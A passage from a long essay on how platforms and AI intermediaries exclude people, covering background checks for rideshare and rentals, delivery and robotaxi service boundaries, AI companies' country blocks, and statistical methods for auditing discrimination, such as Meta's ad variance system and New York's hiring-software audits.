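Rai, Chen and Lin (2024) have since tested this in *Exclusion for Public Safety or Inclusion for Gig Employment*. They collected thousands of criminal reports and court cases involving rideshare drivers, leaving out car accidents and labour disputes. States passed their background-check laws at different times, and the researchers used that variation to estimate the laws' effects.

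Yanzhen Chen, an information systems researcher at HKUST in Hong Kong, explains in an article about the paper that court cases connected with rides fell significantly after a driver-screening law took effect. Screening seems to have protected passengers, but property crime in the same places rose by about 6 per cent. Strict laws, which also barred drivers for offences such as fraud or evading the police more than five years earlier, cut ride-related crime no further than laws aimed at recent, violent or sexual offences, but they raised property crime significantly.

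Chen attributes the rise in property crime to people who lost driving work and turned to theft. This has some support, since the paper found that strict laws did less harm where people had other ways to earn money. The size of the effect is harder to believe. In a state with 100,000 property crimes a year, a 6 per cent rise is 6,000 crimes. If the law shut out 2,000 drivers, they would have to commit an average of three more crimes each per year to account for it. Some of the rise may therefore have had other causes in the states that passed these laws, though this does not affect the finding that strict laws protected passengers no better than narrow ones.

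Safety features inside the app appear to have worked better than the checks. Chen reports that crime fell by up to 30 per cent when Uber introduced tools such as an emergency button, live trip sharing and alerts for unusual stops. The 30 per cent figure is the most favourable estimate, and the HKUST Business Review's chart for the emergency button covers its launch in five states. Still, these tools exclude nobody, and they also work on drivers with no record, who would pass a background check. Airbnb would struggle to copy them because an app can't track what happens inside a rented house the way it tracks a car.

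Ride-hailing drivers also face correlated exclusion. Uber and Lyft have most of the American market, and both use the screening company Checkr for background checks, so both could reject an applicant whom Checkr matches to a stranger's criminal record.

Passengers face lighter checks than drivers. Since September 2024 Uber has verified American riders' identities and shown drivers a badge for those who pass, but people without the badge can still request rides, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber to Verify Riders' Identities as Part of Driver Safety Push* (2024). GAO notes that Uber may ask for identification from riders who pay anonymously, which could include the nineteen-year-old traveller with her prepaid card. Checkr now markets criminal-record checks on passengers to ride-hailing platforms. If platforms bought them widely, an old conviction could prevent someone from getting a ride as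 well as a driving job.

### Renting a home

Landlords buy similar reports, often with a score or recommendation attached. A bad report from a tenant-screening company can leave a family without a home, which is more serious than a holiday spoiled by an Airbnb ban.

The best-known recent case concerned credit rather than criminal records. Mary Louis, a black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher, a federal subsidy that pays much of a tenant's rent. A landlord turned her down after the screening company SafeRent gave her a low score. She and other renters sued, arguing that the score relied on credit history and ignored the voucher, and so harmed black and Hispanic applicants more than others. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders unless outside experts had validated the score. Ignoring a guaranteed source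 of rent is a design fault that could have affected every landlord who used the score.

The Fortune Society, a New York charity that helps people leaving prison, made a similar legal argument about criminal records when it sued a landlord, arguing that rejecting everyone with a record amounts to racial discrimination. Its president, JoAnne Page, told Quartz that landlords should first check whether an applicant can pay, and only then look at the details of any conviction.

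### When employers and landlords cannot ask

Fair-chance laws restrict when a gatekeeper may ask about a criminal record or act on one. The Appeal counts 37 states and more than 150 cities with "ban the box" rules, named after the tick-box on job applications. Seattle, Oakland and Portland passed versions for housing. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down the part of Seattle's law that stopped landlords from asking about criminal records, on free speech grounds. It left in place the part that stopped them from rejecting tenants because of their records.

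The main objection to hiding criminal records is that people who cannot see them will guess, using race as a proxy. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested this by sending about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the introduction of ban-the-box laws, which bar questions about criminal records from job applications. Among employers that had asked the question, white applicants received 7 per cent more callbacks than similar black applicants before the laws and 43 per cent more after. The experiment also showed the problem the laws were meant to address, since employers that asked about records were 63 per cent more likely to call back applicants without one.

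Evidence on actual employment is weaker. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen estimated in 2020 that the laws cut employment among young black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. Anne Burton and David Wasser later corrected errors in the study's dates for the laws. With the corrected dates, the result held in the smaller of two surveys but disappeared in the much larger one.

Marina Gorzig and Deborah Rho emailed landlords under different names before and after Minneapolis limited tenant screening in 2020. They found that discrimination against African American and Somali American men increased after the change.

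The experiments measure how gatekeepers treat black applicants in general, so they don't show that people with records were better off under the old rules. But they weaken the case for the complete ban on checks that the ACLU wanted from Airbnb. Airbnb's hosts can refuse a booking if they don't "feel right" about it, so if the company stopped checking, some hosts might start guessing from a guest's name or photograph whether the guest has a record.

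A check limited to recent, serious offences might reduce the guessing without excluding so many people. The platform could tell hosts that every guest had passed it. Some landlords, such as the New Orleans housing authority, already set a "lookback period" and disregard crimes committed before it.

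## Delivery zones, robotaxi service areas and country blocks

A company can refuse people because they are outside its service area, even if they pass every age and background check. The area's boundary depends mainly on demand, cost, safety and regulation. A company can weigh these without looking at race or income and still draw a boundary that follows racial and income lines.

### How a company draws the boundary

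Delivery is cheapest where customers live close together. In an invented example, a van and driver cost $40 an hour and spend 30 minutes of an eight-hour shift travelling to and from a neighbourhood. If each stop takes two minutes, plus a one-minute drive to the next, the van makes 150 stops at $2.13 each. The distance between stops shrinks roughly with the square root of density, so with a quarter as many customers per square mile, the drive takes two minutes and the van makes about 112 stops at about $2.85 each. A large fall in demand can therefore raise the cost per stop fairly modestly, here by about a third, once a van is in the area.

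Delivery zones depend on the density of paying customers. Amazon's Prime membership costs $139 a year, so a crowded poor neighbourhood can have few members. Slow delivery also gives people less reason to join, much as slow, overpriced broadband puts off subscribers.

Insurance costs also vary by place. *B-Fair* (2026), a paper on fairness in insurance pricing, mapped liability premiums in Chicago and found the highest averages in the postcodes with the largest minority share, on the South and West Sides. These averages aren't adjusted for risk, so they may partly reflect more claims. If a courier company paid more to insure vans in those postcodes and set its delivery boundary by cost, the boundary would follow racial lines even though the company had considered only cost.

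When attacks on drivers are rare, counting them is a poor way to tell which areas are dangerous. Suppose a company serves 20 postcodes, drivers in each one suffer an average of one attack a year, and the company drops any postcode with three or more. The chance of at least three attacks in a postcode is about 8 per cent, so the company would drop one or two of the 20 each year although all of them are equally dangerous. Once its vans stop going there, it collects no new evidence that could justify resuming deliveries. Using a language model's safety ratings instead would add the penalty that Nguyen and Lin found for Hispanic neighbourhoods in Los Angeles.

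Regulators limit where some services, such as driverless taxis, can operate. But they usually decide on an area the company has proposed, so they may not consider neighbourhoods the company didn't ask to serve.

### Same-day delivery in 2016

David Ingold and Spencer Soper of Bloomberg compared census data with the postcodes where Amazon Prime members could get same-day delivery (*Amazon Doesn't Consider the Race of Its Customers. Should It?*, 2016). In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a postcode with the service. In Boston, Amazon left out the mostly black neighbourhood of Roxbury but served the neighbourhoods all around it. In New York, it left out the Bronx.

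Amazon said that race played no part and that it considered factors such as the number of Prime members nearby and the distance to a warehouse. Distance cannot explain why Roxbury was left out, since Amazon was already delivering all around it. The number of Prime members might explain it, but then the boundary would depend on who could afford Prime or had found it worthwhile.

After politicians complained, Amazon promised within weeks to extend same-day delivery to Roxbury, then to the Bronx and Chicago's South Side, and then to the remaining gaps in its same-day cities. This suggests that Amazon could afford to serve the excluded areas, although a company might also accept a loss to end bad publicity. Residents had needed a journalist to compare the delivery maps with census data, because each customer could see only whether her own address qualified.

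### Two postcodes east of the Anacostia River

Six years later, in June 2022, Amazon stopped sending its own vans to two Washington postcodes east of the Anacostia River, 20019 and 20020, according to the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*. It called this a delivery "exclusion" and left the parcels to UPS and the Postal Service. Insurance Journal (2024) describes the neighbourhoods as predominantly black and the postcodes as low-income.

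The attorney general's 2024 lawsuit alleged that about 48,000 Prime members in the two postcodes kept paying full price for much slower delivery. In 2021 more than 72 per cent of their Prime parcels arrived within two days of checkout. By 2023 the figure had fallen to 25 per cent in one postcode and 24 per cent in the other. Across the District it had risen above 74 per cent, so a general slowdown cannot be the cause. According to the suit, Amazon's staff told customers who complained that the delays were never on purpose.

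Amazon did not dispute that it had changed its deliveries. Its spokesperson cited "specific and targeted acts against drivers delivering Amazon packages", according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits*. Kelley Drye's *DC AG Sues Amazon for Failing to Deliver Prime Membership Benefits* (2024), a law firm's summary, mentions reported carjackings. Driver safety is a serious reason, because drivers cannot choose to skip dangerous streets on their rounds. But UPS and postal workers kept delivering in the same streets. The exclusion may have prevented some attacks if the robbers were targeting Amazon's branded vans, but if they were targeting any driver with parcels, it moved the danger to other delivery workers.

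The attorney general accepted that a company may change its operations to protect its workers, but objected that Amazon had hidden the change. Amazon replied that it shows customers an expected delivery date before they pay. That date helps with a single order, but someone deciding whether to buy a year of Prime cannot tell from it that most of her parcels will be late, or that people across the river get theirs sooner.

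Amazon ended the exclusion in April 2026 and settled in October, as Prince Of Petworth (2026) reports in *DC AG*. It will refund $7.25 million in membership fees, or about $150 for each of the 48,000 members if they share it equally, and pay a $1 million penalty. The settlement does not forbid Amazon from slowing deliveries with another exclusion, but it requires safeguards so that customers can make an informed decision about Prime if that happens.

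Customers who sued Amazon on their own were less successful. In March 2026 a federal judge in Washington State dismissed a proposed class action over slow shipping to certain postcodes because the shoppers had not shown that Amazon promised routine two-day delivery (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Beats Claim It Ships Slowly To Some ZIPs, For Now*). The judge let them amend their complaint (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Amazon Defeats Prime Two-Day Delivery Deception Consumer Suit*). Both cases depended on what Amazon had told its customers, so neither tested whether the delivery boundary itself was discriminatory.

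### An agent that accepts only two-day delivery

Suppose a Prime member in one of the two postcodes tells her AI agent to buy a kettle and consider only those that arrive within two days. The agent finds five good ones. If each has the District's 74 per cent chance of meeting the deadline, about four qualify on average, and the agent almost always has at least one to choose from. If each has a 25 per cent chance, about one qualifies on average, and none qualifies 24 per cent of the time (0.75⁵).

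The real figures would differ because the lawsuit's percentages describe parcels people ordered, not products on sale. Kettles from the same warehouse would also tend to be late together, which would make an empty list more common.

With an empty list, the agent might buy a worse kettle from another shop or report that it found nothing suitable. Either way, it would be following her instruction, and she would not learn that the same kettles reach the other side of the river in time. She may not have chosen the rule herself, since a developer could make fast delivery the default for everyone.

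The fix is fairly simple. The agent could treat two-day delivery as a preference and tell her which kettles it dropped and why. It could also look up the same kettle for an address across the river. Few customers would think to make that comparison, and it might have exposed the exclusion years earlier.

### Where robotaxis go

Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It covers only part of each city. The company says it designs its service areas around "the places you actually need to go and want to go" (CleanTechnica, 2026, *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14*).

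In California, the motor vehicle department approves where driverless cars may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. After approval, a company may still open its service in stages, as Waymo did in San Diego. It received permission to offer rides there and in Sacramento in August (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*). In September it began inviting people from a waiting list, and on 14 October it let anyone with the app ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Two weeks later it announced an extension north to La Jolla. In Dallas the waiting-list stage lasted from February to August, so a visitor in spring could have been inside the service area and unable to hail a car.

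Along with the San Diego extension, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) lists new territory in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando and the San Francisco Bay Area. Extensions help more than their size suggests, because both ends of a trip have to be inside the boundary. If 60 per cent of the places people travel to and from are inside, and the two ends of a trip are independent, Waymo can serve 36 per cent of trips. At 80 per cent, it can serve 64 per cent. Real trips are mostly short, so their two ends are on the same side of the boundary more often than this calculation assumes, but people who live near the edge still lose many destinations.

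These maps are harder to link to race or income than Amazon's were. Waymo's early Los Angeles service covered Santa Monica, Beverly Hills and Century City and left out South and East Los Angeles, which have many low-income residents. The October extension ran down the coast through Manhattan Beach, one of the richest towns in California, to Torrance, a more ordinary suburb. But Waymo has also left out places where demand was high. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* describes an early San Francisco test that excluded downtown, where Uber and Lyft had the most trips. Waymo probably left it out because crowded streets are the hardest for its software.

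A good study would therefore need to compare neighbourhoods with similar streets and similar demand, as for broadband, and follow the boundary for several years. A single map cannot show whether Waymo will reach a neighbourhood next spring or never, and waiting three years while richer areas have the service is itself a loss. Demand would be hard to measure fairly here too, because Waymo's waiting lists include only people who have heard of the service and have a phone that runs the app.

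### Delays inside the boundary

People inside the boundary can still get worse service, as the Prime members in Washington did. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in July, simulated fleets of driverless cars on the street networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, taking the start and end of each trip from real taxi records. The aim was to find which trips are delayed when software coordinates a whole fleet to save time overall.

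For each trip, they calculated a slowdown by dividing the time it took by the time it would take on empty roads, so a ten-minute trip that took half an hour had a slowdown of 3. Because slowdowns vary with trip length, they subtracted the average slowdown of trips of similar length, then averaged the remainder for each taxi zone. These averages would all be close to zero if the software treated zones equally, but zones with high averages were clustered together, and the differences between zones grew as more cars used the roads. A trip's starting point mattered more than its destination.

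The average slowdown in the worst starting zone was 2.44 times that in the best with one recent coordination method in Manhattan. If a trip that takes ten minutes on empty roads took 20 minutes from the best zone, it would take about 49 from the worst. Hu and colleagues then tried regularly rerouting a limited number of the most delayed cars around recent congestion. This cut the ratio to 1.99 and shortened trips overall, from 3.6 to 2.8 times the total on empty roads.

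Another method gave priority at junctions to cars that were already running late, but its ratio was 3.42 because those cars stayed on the same congested streets. Fairness and speed did not conflict in Manhattan. The spread between starting zones fell by 45 per cent there, but by only 8 per cent in Chicago and 3 per cent in San Francisco.

The simulation is a stress test, and no passenger today would see delays like these. All the cars set off at once, and in Chicago, even with the best method, total travel time was about 15 times what it would be on empty roads. Hu and colleagues did not look at race or income, so the slow zones might be rich. They also warn that past taxi demand may reflect biased service. A district that taxis avoided would supply few trips to the simulation, so the software could serve it badly without much effect on the results.

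### Rides that people could not get before

App-based services have also reached people whom older ones refused. In her doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Ridehail Revolution*, Anne Brown (2018) found that Lyft had served neighbourhoods home to 99.8 per cent of Los Angeles County's population. She also had students of different races request rides. Taxis were 73 per cent more likely to cancel on Black riders than on white riders. On Uber and Lyft the gap was about 4 percentage points, so there was still discrimination, but far less. The apps helped partly because they assign a driver to each request and record cancellations.

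A driverless car removes this kind of refusal because there is no driver to object to a dog. Julia Cardenas, who leads a San Diego branch of the National Federation of the Blind, told Waymo that she never knows whether a ride-hailing driver will turn away her guide dog, and that a car without a driver ends this worry. In Waymo's *From the road* (2026) post on Dallas, the head of a Texas epilepsy charity makes a similar case for people whose condition prevents them from driving. Waymo chose both quotations for its publicity, so they do not show how common such benefits are. But a driverless car has nobody to fold a wheelchair or walk someone to the door, and the service helps only people who live inside its boundary.

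The possible gains are larger if a public authority plans the service. Ng, Raymer and colleagues (2025), in *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services*, modelled Greater Chicago with shared driverless cars that carry people to stations or all the way to their destination. For each zone, they calculated the share of the region's jobs that residents could reach by public transport within 45 or 60 minutes, then divided it by the share they could reach by car. A zone whose residents could reach 10 per cent of jobs by public transport and 40 per cent by car would score 0.25.

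Adding the shared cars generally narrowed the gaps between zones and between public transport and driving, particularly in city and suburban areas with poor service. The model minimised costs for travellers and operators across the whole region, and a second version gave priority to low-income areas. A private company has no such aim, so the result shows what the technology could do for badly served districts but is weak evidence of what the market will do. Waymo's *how autonomous driving could progress mobility equity* mentions planners in Phoenix who explored using companies like Waymo to take people to public transport stops, roughly the arrangement Ng and colleagues modelled.

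### Countries that AI companies leave out

AI companies exclude whole countries for overlapping reasons. American sanctions have long forbidden most trade with Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Companies also leave out countries whose governments they regard as a security risk, and delay launches where they are unsure of the law.

OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and warns that it may suspend accounts used elsewhere. In July 2024 it began blocking software developers who connected from unsupported places, including mainland China and Hong Kong. China's government also restricts foreign chatbots. Some exclusions have been temporary. ChatGPT was unavailable in Ukraine when it launched in November 2022, but OpenAI opened it there the following February.

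In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by businesses based in unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. It argued that such businesses may have to share data with their governments or help their intelligence services, and that they could use its models for military purposes. A rule based only on location would be easy to evade, since a Chinese parent could buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. But the ownership rule also blocks a subsidiary that sells accounting software and has no connection to the army.

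Regulation explains many of the gaps in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.2 models, released in 2024, did not give individuals domiciled in the EU or companies based there the right to use the versions that handle images, though Europeans could still use other companies' products built on those versions.

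Travellers are most likely to notice a country block when they cross a border. Companies judge location largely by a device's network address, so someone who lands in Hong Kong could lose access to the AI agent that booked her trip just when she needs it to change a hotel. A virtual private network, which makes a device appear to be elsewhere, may restore access but can break the company's terms. It would help her to have a copy of her bookings that she can open without the agent.

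Country blocks depend more on where people live than on their nationality. An Iranian engineer who moves to Berlin gains access to services that a German who moves to Tehran loses. But a newcomer to a supported country may be unable to open an account if they still have a phone number or bank card from an unsupported one. Under Anthropic's ownership rule, a Chinese citizen in Paris can use Claude at home but may be unable to use it at work if her employer has a Chinese parent company.

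Small states have less bargaining power than large ones. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It returned about four weeks later after changing its privacy notices and adding an age check, which was worth the effort for a market of nearly 60 million people. If meeting a country's rules costs $200,000 and each user brings in $5 a year, a company needs 40,000 users to cover the cost within a year, and a country of 60,000 people is unlikely to have that many.

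In practice, size matters less than politics, because many small states have no special rules for companies to meet. OpenAI's 2023 list included Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, and left out China, which has 1.4 billion. A small state is at risk when it wants to regulate. If it demands the protections that Italy got, a company may find it cheaper to leave. Unlike the residents of Roxbury, its citizens can't use votes or newspapers to put pressure on politicians in the company's home country.

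## Auditing AI intermediaries for exclusion

In 2016, a simple audit exposed gaps in Amazon's delivery coverage by comparing delivery maps with census data. Some audits need only public information or an ordinary user account, while others need data that the company keeps private.

### Matched requests

American fair housing groups have long sent pairs of testers, one black and one white, to ask an estate agent about the same flat. The testers give matching incomes and stories, so if the agent offers the flat only to the white tester, race is the most likely reason. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that a tester who received false information could sue, even though she did not intend to rent.

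A paired test of an AI intermediary works the same way. The auditor sends matched requests that differ in one trait and compares the answers. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) invented job applicants, borrowers and patients, and gave each one six names in turn, suggesting a black, Hispanic or white man or woman. They collected 7,909 decisions from four models. The clearest effect was in hiring, where applicants with white men's names scored slightly lower than the others. Names also hint at social class, so the test measures the effect of everything a name suggests, not just race. Each decision was a single reply, so the test would miss anything that goes wrong while an agent searches or books.

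A paired test can show that a trait changed the answer, but not how many real people lose out. The result also depends on how the request is worded. Morla and colleagues cite research by Karvonen and Marks, who found that telling models not to discriminate worked in bare test prompts but not in prompts with realistic detail. Auditors of chatbots also have to hold a conversation, because a single message often doesn't reveal a difference in treatment, according to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026).

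Synthetic user profiles extend the method to systems that learn from behaviour. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes 1,120 AI agents that used the social network X for 24 days, each playing one of 14 invented people. On average, demographic traits had almost no effect on what the agents saw, but individual personas showed about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce. An audit that reports only averages could therefore miss differences in how a system treats some kinds of user.

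### Places, logs and simulations

An auditor cannot vary who lives in a neighbourhood the way they can vary the name on a request. The closest substitute is to compare neighbourhoods matched in other respects, as Nguyen and Lin did with crime in Los Angeles. Matching gives weaker evidence than a paired test because the neighbourhoods may differ in something nobody measured. It works best for service areas, where an auditor can compare similar streets on either side of a boundary.

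Logs are the only one of these sources that covers real customers. They can show which rule led to a refusal, and an auditor can then check the customer's documents to see whether they met that rule. *Pramana* (2026) points out that auditing a closed hiring tool means rebuilding each applicant's score from logs afterwards, and proposes software that records its evidence as it makes each decision. But the company keeps the logs and may control what an auditor sees. Logs also omit any guesthouse that never entered the candidate set, and if customers use anonymous agents, a seller's logs cannot show which groups it refused.

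Auditors can simulate what happens when many systems interact, which is hard to test on real people. Morla and colleagues mention a simulation by Madigan and others in which several agents scored credit together and produced a bias that came from no single agent, so testing each agent separately would have missed it. But a simulation's results depend on its assumptions, as with the robotaxi fleets that all set off at once.

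### Measuring the gap

Suppose a booking platform gets 1,000 requests from each of two groups and accepts only people who meet its rules, but wrongly refuses some who do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who meet the rules | 900 | 800 |
| People accepted | 810 | 640 |
| Selection rate | 81% | 64% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 20% |

The ratio of selection rates is

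(accepted in B / requests from B) ÷ (accepted in A / requests from A) = 0.64/0.81 = 0.79.

Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline that American federal agencies use in employment, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. The platform's ratio is just below 0.8.

The false rejection rate is the share of eligible people whom the platform refuses. The two groups' rates differ by 160/800 − 90/900, or 10 percentage points. If the platform stopped making these errors, the selection ratio would rise to 800/900, or 0.89, and the platform would pass the selection ratio test. The rest of the gap comes from the eligibility rules themselves. An auditor needs both the selection ratio and the false rejection rate, because a platform could apply an unjustified rule perfectly and have no false rejections.

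The ratio can also hide large differences in refusal rates when most people are accepted. Among those who meet the rules, the platform serves 90 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.89, yet it refuses people in group B twice as often.

For service areas, the useful measure is coverage, the share of a group that the company actually serves:

coverage of group *g* = Σ(*n*₍g,z₎ × *s*₍z₎) / Σ*n*₍g,z₎,

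where *n*₍g,z₎ is the number of the group's members who live in area *z*, and *s*₍z₎ is the share of requests that the company fulfils there. If 60,000 of a city's 100,000 white residents live in postcodes with full service, and 30,000 of its 100,000 black residents do, the coverage is 60 and 30 per cent. It is better to measure *s* than to read it off the company's map. Amazon still delivered to the two Washington postcodes that its own vans skipped, only more slowly.

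### How many requests an audit needs

Small audits often miss real gaps. Suppose an auditor wants to detect service rates of 80 and 90 per cent. She accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap where none exists (the significance level), and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding the gap if it is real (the power). With *p*₁ = 0.8, *p*₂ = 0.9 and their average *p* = 0.85, the number of requests she needs from each group is

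*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= (0.99 + 0.42)² / 0.01 ≈ 199.

The sample size formula divides by the square of the gap, so smaller gaps take many more requests to detect. Telling 88 per cent from 90 per cent takes about 3,840 requests per group.

The formula assumes that requests are independent, but repeated requests about the same address are not. If the auditor makes ten requests per address, and the correlation between answers about the same address is 0.5, she has to multiply the total by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. She would then need about 1,095 requests per group, and would learn far more from testing 110 addresses ten times each than from testing ten addresses 110 times each.

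Language models pose another problem for auditors because their answers vary even when the request stays the same. Auditors often measure this noise by running one request twice, then compare it with the spread between the highest and lowest group. With more than two groups, this comparison overstates disparity, because the range of several random numbers is on average wider than the gap between two. For a normal distribution, the average range is 2.53 standard deviations with six draws and 1.13 with two, so six groups that a model treated identically would still give a ratio of about 2.25. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues found a ratio of about 2.4 across six groups and took it for a substantial disparity. They now compare the six-group spread with the range of six repeated runs.

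### Skewed ads on Facebook

The best-documented case of an audit leading to a remedy is in advertising. Facebook's ad system is an AI intermediary because it selects which users see an ad for a job or a flat. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude users with certain "ethnic affinities" from housing ads. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested whether ads would still reach a skewed audience if the advertiser excluded nobody.

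The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, changing the content while keeping the target audience and budget the same. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers built their audiences in a way that let them infer it from where viewers lived. In the most extreme case, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85 per cent female, and ads for taxi company jobs reached one that was 75 per cent black.

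Users' clicks, rather than Facebook's software, might have caused these differences in delivery. To check, the researchers made images so transparent that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the picture. Delivery still differed depending on the hidden picture, so Facebook's system had probably classified the images and predicted who would be interested before anyone responded. Budget also affected delivery. Identical ads reached an audience that was over 55 per cent male on a very low budget and under 45 per cent male on a high one, so an advertiser could exclude some women just by spending little.

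### The settlement and the system Meta built

The US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in June 2022 and settled within a week. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. More importantly, the company agreed to build a variance reduction system for housing ads.

The system compares the people who saw an ad with the people who could have seen it. For sex, the "variance" is

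½(|*e*₍men₎ − *d*₍men₎| + |*e*₍women₎ − *d*₍women₎|),

where *e* is a group's share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads its members usually see, and *d* is its share of the ad's views. If the eligible audience is half men and the ad's views are 40 per cent men, the variance is 10 per cent. When the gap grows, software raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for the next viewer to close it. It works from the ad's overall figures without seeing the viewer's own race or sex, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* sets the targets for the end of 2023. The variance had to be 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of housing ads by sex and 81 per cent by estimated race.

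Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported the first independent test of Meta's mitigation system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system switched on for only one ad in each pair. They used 18 pairs to measure variance by race and 18 to measure variance by sex. Without the system, racial variance was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10 per cent in every pair and below 5 per cent in 15.

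This result is a little weaker than it looks because the researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience. They estimated its make-up from the average audience of the ads run with the system on, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The test shows that the system gave ads for golf and for black women's hair products much the same racial mix, but not that this mix matched the eligible audience.

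But with the system on, ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people for the same money, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 per cent. In four of six pairs for the hair product, both of the groups compared saw the ad less. A renter from a group that used to miss out may gain little if the platform closes the gap by advertising the flat to fewer people in every group.

Imana and colleagues found two gaps in the settlement's terms. The targets count views, not people, so if the eligible audience were evenly split, an ad that 100 men saw once each and one woman saw 100 times would have a perfect score. They also count every ad equally, although a few ads get most of the views. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the researchers calculated that if Meta let the largest 19 per cent miss the racial target, those ads would account for 78.9 per cent of all views. There is no evidence that Meta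 has done this.

Meta later extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. The researchers ran the hair ad again under each label. Its audience was 43 to 44 per cent black as a housing ad and 55 to 60 per cent black as a job or credit ad, compared with 60 to 65 per cent without the system. In this small test, the system made a large difference only under the housing label, for which the settlement does set targets.

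The official reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, could not have found most of this. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and sent it summary data every four months. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from Meta's numbers but ran no test ads and received no information on cost. The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026.

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, splitting an ad's budget equally between four groups defined by race and sex and running a separate campaign for each. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. But an advertiser needs to know which group each person belongs to, and often doesn't. *Into the Unknown* (2026) deals with this missing data problem and notes that Meta's system covers only Meta's own platforms.

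Outside audits have since supported other cases against Meta. The campaign group Global Witness placed British job ads without targeting either sex. Men made up 96 per cent of the people who saw an ad for mechanics, and women made up 95 per cent of those who saw one for nursery nurses. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted the group's research as enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*. The presumption matters because it leaves Meta, which has the data, to explain the pattern. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October, which Meta rejected.

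### New York's audits of hiring software

Meta's audits followed a lawsuit, but New York City requires audits of certain hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for bias by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

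*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The missing reports do not prove that employers broke the law, because the law applies only where software plays the predominant role in a decision. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that an employer whose managers play that role can properly say the law does not cover it. Applicants cannot tell whether an employer without a report is exempt or ignoring the law.

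The published audits are probably not typical either. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that most looked favourable, and explains why a lawyer might advise an employer with a bad result not to publish. The law also leaves much to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law does not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

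The prescribed measure also has a flaw. When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, and *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias. Suppose that half of each group scores above the median, but 8 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women are in the top 5 per cent, whom the employer interviews. The official ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity, but women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

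Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a data analysis division, and is paying more attention to algorithmic decisions. That may produce more audits, but an employer can still avoid the law by giving a manager the final say.

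### Paid auditors and independent researchers in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay an independent firm for a yearly audit of whether they meet their obligations under the Act. The firm must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any opinion other than "positive" must include recommendations and a timetable, according to the text of the Act in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

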